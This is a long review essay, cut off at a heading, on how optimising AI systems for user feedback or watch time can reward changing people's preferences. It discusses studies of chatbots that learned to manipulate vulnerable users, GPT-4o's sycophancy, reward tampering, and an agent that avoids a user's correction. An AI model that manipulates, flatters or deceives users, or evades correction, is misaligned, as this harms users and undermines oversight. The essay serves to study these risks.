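Before any large public failure of models trained on user feedback, Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users in several everyday settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

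If manipulation wins approval from 2% of users and the other 98% notice no difference, average approval goes up, so a company that compares averages will count the new model as an improvement. The 2% was a setting in the simulation, not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. Unlike real users, simulated users also can't complain to a newspaper, compare experiences or stop using the product.

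On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were then using each week. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please the user at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

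The update had added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Let P be the main reward, U the expected user rating and w the weight on user ratings:

reward = (1 − w)P + wU

| Reply | P | U | Reward at w = 0.4 | Reward at w = 0.6 |
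|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The honest reply scores higher at weights below 0.5, and the flattering reply scores higher at weights above it. Training keeps pushing the model towards whichever reply scores higher, so a modest change in the weight can change the model's behaviour a lot, even though the users' tastes are the same in both columns.

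OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users in a comparison test seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should and had changed the model's instructions. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later.

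This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company calls it an early assessment. It gives no figures for how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal or for the share of users who disliked the new model. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats, which OpenAI says made sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode still shows that approval of single replies, even from real users, can lead a company to make changes it regrets within days.

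OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That is an improvement, but long-term satisfaction is a proxy too, and someone who has spent six months getting used to flattery may be satisfied with it.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Few experiments have measured liking and wanting separately while people use an AI system for weeks. The best is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

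The versions differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship with the user, through humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and expressions of interest. The team controlled this with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers v that they added to the network's internal activity h:

h′ = h + λv

The chatbot was warmest at λ = 1, behaved normally at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. A participant can often talk a chatbot out of a written instruction to be friendly, but can't easily override a change to its internal activity.

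The table below compares the versions that sought relationships (λ above 0) with those that avoided them (λ below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Average advantage of relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
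| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm versions' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to about 4 in the twentieth, because people slowly tired of them and came to like the cold versions more. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the advantage would have disappeared after about twelve more sessions. A company that trains on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate the long-run appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

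Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Meanwhile, the feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting no longer tracked liking, as can happen in addiction.

The conclusion may be right, but their measures are not quite the ones Berridge would use. An "engaging" chatbot could be one that people like or one they want to continue with. Feeling sad at parting is different from feeling a pull to come back, and most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Everyone talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so the experiment couldn't show who would have chosen to use it more.

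The wish for future companionship is better evidence. The team randomly assigned people to versions of the chatbot, measured this wish before and after the four weeks, and adjusted for the earlier answers. Few other results in this field come as close to showing that an AI system changed people's preferences. Four weeks with a warmer chatbot shifted the wish by about 6 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). In a parallel study, 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot only once, and a month later the warmer versions had made no significant difference to this wish. Nobody has reported whether the shift lasted after the daily conversations stopped.

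Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0% of them. Liking fell in 41.1% of all participants and wanting rose in 68.2%, so if the two trends had been unrelated, 28% would have shown both by chance. The observed share was lower because people's liking and wanting moved together somewhat more often than chance would predict.

The comparison between versions avoids this problem. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person showed both more wanting and less liking. When people talked about emotional matters to a relationship-seeking version, the figure was one in 11. These risks are small for one person but could affect many people, because a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

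Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version did worse. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. An optimiser that could adjust only warmth would soon stop, having gained a few points on a hundred-point scale, but one without that restriction could look for other traits to adjust. When the team scored 100 existing models for the same behaviour, the typical 2025 model scored about λ = 0.3, not far below the peak.

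### Small effects on wellbeing

If these systems were making people happier or more miserable, measures of wellbeing should show it. Kirk and colleagues gave participants questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks. Relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with the colder ones. The 95% confidence interval was narrow, from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the sample was large enough for this null result to be informative.

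The choice of topic made slightly more difference. People assigned to discuss their emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people assigned to discuss politics. The political conversations may have helped a little. The difference does not mean that the emotional conversations did harm, because people who had them ended up about as well as those in the single-conversation study.

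People's mood was 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale just after they talked to a relationship-seeking version, but this benefit declined over the month. The decline resembles the adaptation found in long-term studies of happiness, though it happened much faster.

Cutting back on social media has similarly modest effects. Allcott and colleagues paid people to use their phones less. The participants reported better concentration and less distraction, but no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The same paper cites experiments from 2019 and 2020 in which using social media lowered wellbeing, so the evidence is mixed.

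Small average effects are compatible with serious harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young chatbot users, and a general-population trial that monitors participants for distress is unlikely to include such cases. But the averages matter a good deal for the argument about pleasure. These systems have been much better at producing wanting than liking, since people spend hours on them or increasingly want more, but become almost no happier.

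### Feeds of generated video

Karpathy's prediction was about video. Two large companies have since offered feeds made entirely of AI-generated clips, but neither feed has proved irresistible so far.

OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025 with the post *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to capture the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that short videos attract on TikTok and its rivals. *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* reports estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to about 1.1 million by February. Over its lifetime the app took in about $2.1 million from sales of extra video credits.

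Downloads count new users, so the figures don't measure how many people stopped using the app or how long the rest spent on it each day. They suggest, though, that the novelty wore off quickly. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026 and, according to its help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, ended the app on 26 April. It set 24 September as the end date for the service that let other companies' software use Sora.

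OpenAI seems to have closed its Sora video app because it used too much computing power, not because it was addictive. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive said he got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. The headline suggests that OpenAI closed Sora for the same reason, but the article's summary says that Sora consumed too much computing power. *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) also points to computing power, which all the leading AI companies were short of. OpenAI could therefore bring the app back when video gets cheaper to generate.

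Part of Sora may still return. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reported on 12 October that OpenAI was discussing access to the model with a start-up that makes AI video for filmmakers and was co-founded by a former head of Sora's research. The customers would be filmmakers, so this would not bring back the feed.

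Meta launched its own AI video feed, Vibes, inside the Meta AI app in September 2025. Users generate clips from scratch or remix ones from the feed. *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* (Social Media Today) reports that by February 2026 Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico. Meta said that the amount of content people generated in its AI app had tripled in a year, but the article notes that this comparison is flattering because Vibes did not exist a year earlier. *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* (Kumari, 2026) adds that Meta gave no usage numbers and said that people were sending many of the videos directly to friends.

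In both apps, a person decided what each clip should show. Generation made clips easier to produce, but the supply still depended on users' ideas, the part of the old system that Karpathy expected optimisation to replace. Neither app tested his prediction that a network trained directly on viewers' reactions would be far more powerful, so their weak results are little evidence of how such a network would perform.

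Kaon AI, a start-up that PYMNTS also describes, comes closer to the idea. Its chief executive, Jay Dang, says it generates new video in real time instead of recommending existing videos, guided by each user's interests and moment-to-moment choices. He argues that a recommender can't help someone if nobody ever made the perfect video for them. This is the company's own account of its product, and adapting a story to a person's choices, as a video game does, is different from training the generator to maximise their viewing time.

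Companies have already trained text models on user reactions. The GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, shows how easily this can go wrong. OpenAI reversed the update quickly because the flattery was obvious. A video generator trained on watch time might go wrong without any viewer finding it strange, because each clip would just be a little harder to stop watching. The company would only see watch time rise, unless it also asked viewers the next day whether they were glad they had kept watching.

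## Formal models of an optimiser that can change preferences

Watch time can rise because the videos have improved or because the viewers have changed, and a company that looks only at the total can't tell which. A training procedure that maximises total watch time rewards both equally. AI safety researchers have built mathematical models of this problem that show when an optimiser would score higher by changing people's preferences than by satisfying the ones they already have.

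Most methods for fitting an AI system to human preferences assume that the system can't change those preferences. They describe what a person wants with a fixed *reward function*, a rule that gives every possible event a number, and the system looks for the actions with the highest total. With a fixed rule, it can raise the total only by bringing about better events. If its actions can alter the rule, it can also raise the total by making the person easier to please.

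### A viewer with two sets of tastes

Suppose a feed can either serve a viewer's present tastes, which scores 5 a day, or spend three days converting the viewer to a kind of video that it makes exceptionally well. The viewer doesn't enjoy being converted, so those three days score only 2 each, but every later day scores 9. Over ten days, serving present tastes scores 50 and conversion scores 3 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 69, so the optimiser converts the viewer. Over four days, the totals are 20 and 15, so it doesn't. Conversion has the higher total over any period of six days or more.

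The converted viewer gives all the 9s. If the original viewer would rate the converted life at 1 a day, conversion is worth 3 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 13 to them, compared with 50 for being left alone. The score of 69 doesn't reflect this because the viewer no longer holds their original opinion by the tenth day.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this result for cases where every action has a definite outcome and the change is permanent. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, changing the person is the best plan over any long enough period. Lower scores during the change only make that period longer. If each of the three days of conversion scored −1,000, conversion would still give a higher total score after 757 days, a little over two years.

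### Whose ratings count

The usual model of a decision-maker is a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world:

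T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

In this *dynamic reward* model, different versions of the same person can score the same day differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every version the person could become. They say that a system influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

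The feed example is normatively ambiguous. Suppose the converted viewer would give the old videos 3 a day, and looks back on every day of the new ones, including the first three, as worth 9. The ten-day totals are then:

| What the feed does | Rated day by day | Rated by the original viewer | Rated by the converted viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves present tastes | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Converts the viewer | 69 | 13 | 90 |

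To get a definite answer, a designer must decide whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Who rates each day | Converts over ten days? | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are that day | Yes | Rewards changes that make people easier to please |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | Yes | Ignores everyone they were before |
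| Initial | The person as they were at the start | No | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | No, if their tastes would have stayed the same | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | The person as they are that day, but the system must leave their preferences to develop naturally | No | Often allows only inaction |
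| Myopic | The person as they are that day, with no thought for later days | No | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | Whichever version the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to know which version that is |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No | Often allows only inaction |

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. The final objective makes some sense because people often understand an experience better afterwards, but the optimiser can change the preferences they will judge it by. Over four days, an optimiser using the real-time objective leaves the viewer alone. Under the final objective, converting the viewer scores 4 × 9 = 36 and leaving them alone scores 20, so the optimiser converts them. Carroll and colleagues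 see a resemblance between the final objective and the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge finished replies, and which can reward flattery of the kind that GPT-4o produced.

Using the initial ratings would protect the viewer in the example, but not everyone starts from preferences worth protecting. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would then encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months might not help, because the chatbot may have kept his preferences from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that, across whole populations, systems that tie people strongly to their historical preferences fit a changing society less and less well.

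Optimising the initial objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant scored on that ambition persuades him to become one. He hates it and rates each step of his new life at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still scored on his old ambition.

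Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD), is meant to avoid favouring any one version of the person. It accepts a policy only if every version the person could become rates it at least as highly as having no system. From the acceptable policies, it picks one that no other acceptable policy improves on for one version without being worse for another. Suppose the original viewer values a day without a feed at 4 and the converted viewer values it at 2. Serving present tastes is acceptable because they value it at 5 and 3 a day, respectively. Conversion fails because the original viewer values it at 13 in total, compared with 40 for ten days without a feed.

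Now suppose the converted viewer would rate the old videos at 1 instead of 3. Then serving present tastes also fails, and doing nothing is the only one of these options left. But the converted viewer will never exist unless the feed creates them, so their objection seems a poor reason to deny the actual viewer a feed they like.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD on roughly these grounds and say that it reduces the whole problem to triviality. That goes a little too far, since the rule selects something better than inaction whenever every version would accept it. They object more broadly that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so a system should control its influence instead of trying to have none. Carroll and colleagues also recognise the benefits, and mention teaching and therapy, where influencing people is much of the purpose.

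Later work has mostly focused on finding better ways to track change over time. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a proposal to judge a system by people's satisfaction over a whole sequence of events instead of by single outputs. This would reveal the viewer's three bad days, but it wouldn't settle whether the converted viewer's satisfaction should count.

### Changing the reward function or deceiving it

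*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an artificial agent can interfere with its own rewards. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that turns information into reward. In *input tampering*, it leaves the rule unchanged but gives it misleading information.

They illustrate both in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The agent is meant to gain a point for each diamond and lose one for each rock. In one version, it can step on floor tiles that change these values, and it gets the highest score by making rocks worth a point too and collecting everything. In another, it can add fake diamonds to what it sees, as if by taping small pictures to its camera lens.

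Their human examples are electrodes and virtual reality. They class Olds's rats and Portenoy's patient as reward function tampering, because the current raises the reward regardless of what is happening in the world. They class virtual reality as input tampering, because it gives an intact brain false information about where the person is.

A pleasure-optimised generator at first resembles virtual reality. The viewer's reward system works as before, and the video supplies faces, voices and jokes that would normally indicate good company. Whether this is tampering depends on the purpose of the video. A very funny video succeeds if the purpose is only to amuse someone for an hour, but it may be tampering if the purpose is to make their life go well, because their reward system is responding to company that isn't there.

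When the generator changes the viewer's tastes, the process resembles reward function tampering, because the viewer's response is the rule that scores the generator and the generator has altered that rule. The argument's fourth premise requires this kind of change. A video that deceives someone for an evening doesn't produce it, since the viewer still has the same values when the video ends and may well be annoyed at the deception.

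One of Everitt and colleagues' remedies is to score every future plan by the agent's current reward function, so the agent gains nothing by adopting a more generous one. How well this works depends on whether the agent plans for future changes to its reward function. In one grid example, the function wrongly rewards gathering rocks at first, and a user can correct it. An agent that plans for the correction avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to avoid the user, and gathers diamonds as intended.

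The remedy also assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This may be nearly true of a program inside a robot, but it isn't true of a viewer's tastes, which affect whether the viewer opens the app tomorrow. A feed scored by the viewer's original tastes could still gain by changing the viewer's tastes if that made the viewer come back more often.

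*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes training a system only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the user's preferences. A recommender, for example, gets credit for matching a viewer's existing preferences but not for making the viewer easier to please. The system then has no incentive to change preferences or to keep them fixed, though it may still change them by accident.

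### Short horizons

The simplest remedy in the feed example is to count only the reward from the next few days. With a horizon of five days or less, conversion is a losing plan. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, because training never rewards the result.

But some influence raises the score immediately. Suppose good clips score 5 and a misleading headline scores 6, but the headline makes the viewer trust the feed less, so every later score is 3 points lower. An optimiser that maximises only today's score chooses the headline, and keeps choosing headlines because they still score 3 and good clips now score 2. After ten days it has 6 + 9 × 3 = 33 points, compared with 50 for showing only good clips. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive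 for influence, because a long horizon makes more manipulation worthwhile and a short one leaves out the losses it causes later.

It is also hard to be sure that a system is short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms that change their own future inputs. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning to predict better, but also by making its users more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones. They call an incentive to cause such changes *hidden* if the algorithm learns as though it weren't there, and they show that changing the training method can reveal it.

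In one of their tests, an algorithm plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. An algorithm that maximises only its current reward should always defect, and the basic version nearly always did. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with duplicates of the highest-scoring fifth. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Copies that cooperated tended to have cooperated before, so they scored higher and survived selection.

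A company could do the same by accident. If it ran twenty versions of a video generator for a month and kept those with the most watch time, it would favour any version that happened to make viewers want to watch more, even if it had trained every version only on viewers' responses to the current clip.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each copy to a different environment at every step, so that another copy receives any later reward its actions produce. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed its users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60%, so a test on a weak recommender could have missed it.

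Another approach keeps the short horizon but adds human foresight. *MONA* (2025) describes training on the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. On the first day of conversion, the feed earns 3 points less than it would by serving present tastes, so the overseer would have to give conversion more than 3 extra points of approval for training to favour it. The converted viewer's later enthusiasm doesn't count toward that total. This protects the viewer if the overseer judges well and the feed hasn't changed the overseer's preferences too.

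### Penalising the change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Carroll wrote with Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and colleagues before the dynamic reward model, describes a network trained on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. A company could use these predictions to check for unwanted shifts before releasing the recommender.

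They also changed what the recommender maximises. It is still rewarded for items that suit the user's current preferences, but it is now rewarded equally for items that would have suited the user at the start and for items that would suit the user after a period of random recommendations. The random recommendations are a proxy for how preferences would drift without a system steering them.

Everything took place in simulation. The simulated users' preferences lay on a circle, and users in certain parts of it chose more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving people there. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated users:

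| Whose preferences score the items | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user as they have become | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user as they were at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by giving people things their earlier selves would, on average, have slightly disliked. The penalty largely prevented this. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so the rise in the sum shows that the training worked but doesn't show that anyone would be better off.

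Engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that the paper describes as slight but few companies would accept unless forced to. They may prefer to shift users' preferences in the other direction. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them.

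The predictive network also overestimated the sum for the recommender that most needed checking. When the team trained an unpenalised recommender on choices simulated by the network, the network estimated a sum of 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The network still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, which is the comparison a company would need.

A penalty that prevents conversion over a short period may also fail over a longer one. In the feed example, suppose the optimiser adds w times the original viewer's rating to the day-by-day score. With w = 0.6, serving present tastes over ten days scores 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80, and conversion scores 69 + 0.6 × 13 = 76.8, so the optimiser does not convert the viewer. Over 13 days the scores are 104 and 105.6, so it does. Only a weight of at least 1 prevents conversion over every period. A company that tested the 0.6 weight for only ten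 days would wrongly conclude that it was large enough.

### Asking for consent

People often want their preferences to change, for example to start enjoying exercise or stop wanting cigarettes. A penalty on all preference change would discourage a system from helping them. A natural alternative is to let the system change people's preferences only in ways they have agreed to.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that the dynamic reward model can represent such wishes only indirectly. They suggest letting a reward function rate changes from one reward function to another, as well as events in the world. The original viewer could then give a low rating to becoming the converted viewer, regardless of how the converted viewer would rate the change.

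A person can consent to a series of small changes in their preferences and end up with preferences they would have refused at the start. Suppose a viewer's tastes lie along a line, and the viewer accepts any move of up to one unit from their current position. Ten one-unit moves in the same direction take the viewer ten units away, although at the start they would have accepted a move of only one unit. Measuring every move from the starting point prevents this, but it also means that an early preference can block later changes of mind.

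The same conflict arises in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, in which Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A rule that only requires her consent doesn't determine which request the assistant should obey. Portenoy's patient made similarly conflicting requests about her stimulator.

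The wording of a request for consent can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the outcomes are the same. An optimiser that wrote its own requests would learn which wording gets people to agree, so someone else would have to write them.

Kanwal and Tran's own proposal is to maximise a person's estimated well-being within limits on how the system may change them. One limit, on regret, is that the person must not be too dissatisfied with the course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end. Kanwal and Tran call this reflective endorsement, but it is a weaker condition than approval on informed reflection. It also has the same weakness as the final objective, because the converted viewer, who gives conversion 90 out of a possible 90,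 would easily pass.

Another limit concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. If D measures that conflict at each step t, the system must keep

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

below a fixed amount, where γ is at most 1 and can make later conflict count for less. This would have raised an alarm about Portenoy's patient, who wanted the current and also wanted to be rid of it. But an optimiser can reduce the conflict by weakening the disapproval instead of the craving. Kanwal and Tran therefore also need their limit on how far a system may shift someone's preferences. They present the scheme as a sketch, and nobody has yet shown how to measure D in a living person.

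### What the models take for granted

The simulations show that an optimiser will use a means of changing people if it has one, but not that a real optimiser would have one, because the researchers built the means into the simulations. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, showing people an article on a topic always increased their interest in it. The 2022 recommender study deliberately used a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that a standard learning algorithm came to shift its users' preferences, and Williams and Carroll's chatbots learned to manipulate their users, but the users in both studies were also simulated.

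Experiments are needed to show how easily an optimiser can change people's preferences. In the feed example, a viewer's rating of a way of life rises from 1 to 9 in three days, a far larger and faster shift than Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots produced in four weeks. If real shifts are small, slow or temporary, the optimiser may never gain back what it gives up to produce them, and the theorem about permanent change doesn't apply.

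Adding up scores from different versions of a person also assumes that they use the same scale. The converted viewer may report 9 for a feeling the original viewer would have rated 4.5. Conversion would then be worth 6 + 7 × 4.5 = 37.5 over ten days, less than the 50 from leaving the viewer alone. An optimiser that works from reported ratings would still convert the viewer. A brain signal doesn't obviously avoid the problem, since someone would still have to show that a given reading means the same amount of pleasure before and after the change.

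Most of the proposed safeguards also depend on knowing how a person would have developed without the system. A company can estimate this by withholding the feed from some users at random. The comparison becomes less useful when everyone's friends use the feed, and nearly useless for someone who has grown up with it.

Carroll and colleagues assume in the 2024 paper that the designer knows every reward function and how actions change it. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between versions of a person is difficult even with perfect knowledge. They also point out that changing the story behind a model, without changing its mathematics, can make the same influence seem welcome. For example, a lonely man's sister might pressure him into going to choir practice. He might rate each of the first three evenings 2 and every later one 9, although beforehand he would have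 rated a life of choral singing 1. These scores are the same as the viewer's, but most people would think his sister had done him a favour. Anyone who approves of the choir and objects to the feed must be relying on something other than the scores, such as how the change came about or the man's new friends.

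## The experience machine: what people say they would choose

People might approve of the choir and object to the feed because they care about more than how their lives feel. Nozick (1974) devised a thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* to isolate that concern, and philosophers have since put versions of it to hundreds of people. The answers are relevant to the argument's third premise, because we might expect someone who refuses a lifetime of perfect pleasure to resist a very good video feed too.

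### Nozick's offer

In this thought experiment, a customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, while neuropsychologists make them think and feel that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. The customer chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, they don't know they are in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

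Nozick expected people to refuse, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has been in the tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine confines people to a reality no deeper than what other people can construct. He then imagined more machines to supply what the first one lacks, such as one that turns its users into the sort of person they want to be. He still thought something was missing, because these machines would be living our lives for us.

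Nozick's target was *hedonism* about well-being, the view that a life is good for the person living it only to the extent that it is pleasant. If hedonism were true, plugging in would be the obvious choice. The argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. Most people would refuse to plug in, and the best explanation is that something besides experience is good for them. In his 1989 version, Nozick goes further and claims that contact with reality matters whether or not we want it. A survey could not prove or disprove that claim. But many other philosophers have treated the expected refusals as enough to refute hedonism, and surveys can check whether people do refuse and why.

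### What people answered

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students whether they would connect to the machine as Nozick described it in 1974. Sixty-six (84%) refused. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused did not accept some condition of the scenario. For example, some worried that the machine would break down. Others said that they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had told readers to ignore these.

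Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the scenario in 2010. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to the door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24. Of those told nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to unplug, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

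He concluded that people mostly dislike leaving the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. The Internet Encyclopedia quotes only the 13%, which makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was, because few people would choose prison. With 24 people in a group, the true figure behind the 54% could easily be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

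Weijers tried to remove the bias by making the choice about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring his family and friends, 54.5% of the students chose the machine. (Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, puts the sample at 82, but the 77 in Weijers's own notes fits the percentage, since 42 out of 77 is 54.5% and no whole number out of 82 is.)

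The share of people choosing the machine had risen by about 40 points from Nozick's version, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) divides that rise among three changes to the story. Removing practical worries added 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past spent half in the machine added another 12. Only the last change was aimed directly at status quo bias, although choosing for someone else may also weaken it. Status quo bias therefore seems to explain between 12 and 24 of the 40 points, much less than the debate's usual emphasis on it suggests.

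Later surveys changed other parts of the offer:

| Survey | What people chose between | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's machine or their own life | 16% |
| De Brigard | Staying in the machine or an unspecified real life | 46% |
| Weijers | For Boris, a far more enjoyable machine or reality | 54.5% |
| Rowland | For Boris, an equally enjoyable machine or reality | 10% |
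| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | A short version of Nozick's machine or reality | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | A pill that gives the pleasure without the tank, or ordinary life | 53% |
| Weijers, 2018 | A permanent place in a machine or their own life | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, after family and friends have all plugged in | 68% |

The pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. Its user still has real friends and a real job, though the feelings may not suit the circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes it a different question from Nozick's. Even so, the 24-point difference implies that many of the people who turned down the machine were objecting to the tank or the illusion, and would have been happy to accept the pleasure.

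Weijers's 2018 surveys used American workers recruited online, 140 in the first and 101 in the second. In the second survey's scenario, the respondents' family and friends have all entered machines of their own. Respondents will never meet them again whether or not they enter a machine, though the machine supplies improved copies. That one change raised acceptance by 26 points, so much of what people want from reality seems to be the particular people in it. It also suggests that "status quo bias" is partly a misnomer, since wanting to keep one's friends isn't irrational. The philosopher Basil Smith had objected that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by unplugging.

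### Do philosophers answer more consistently?

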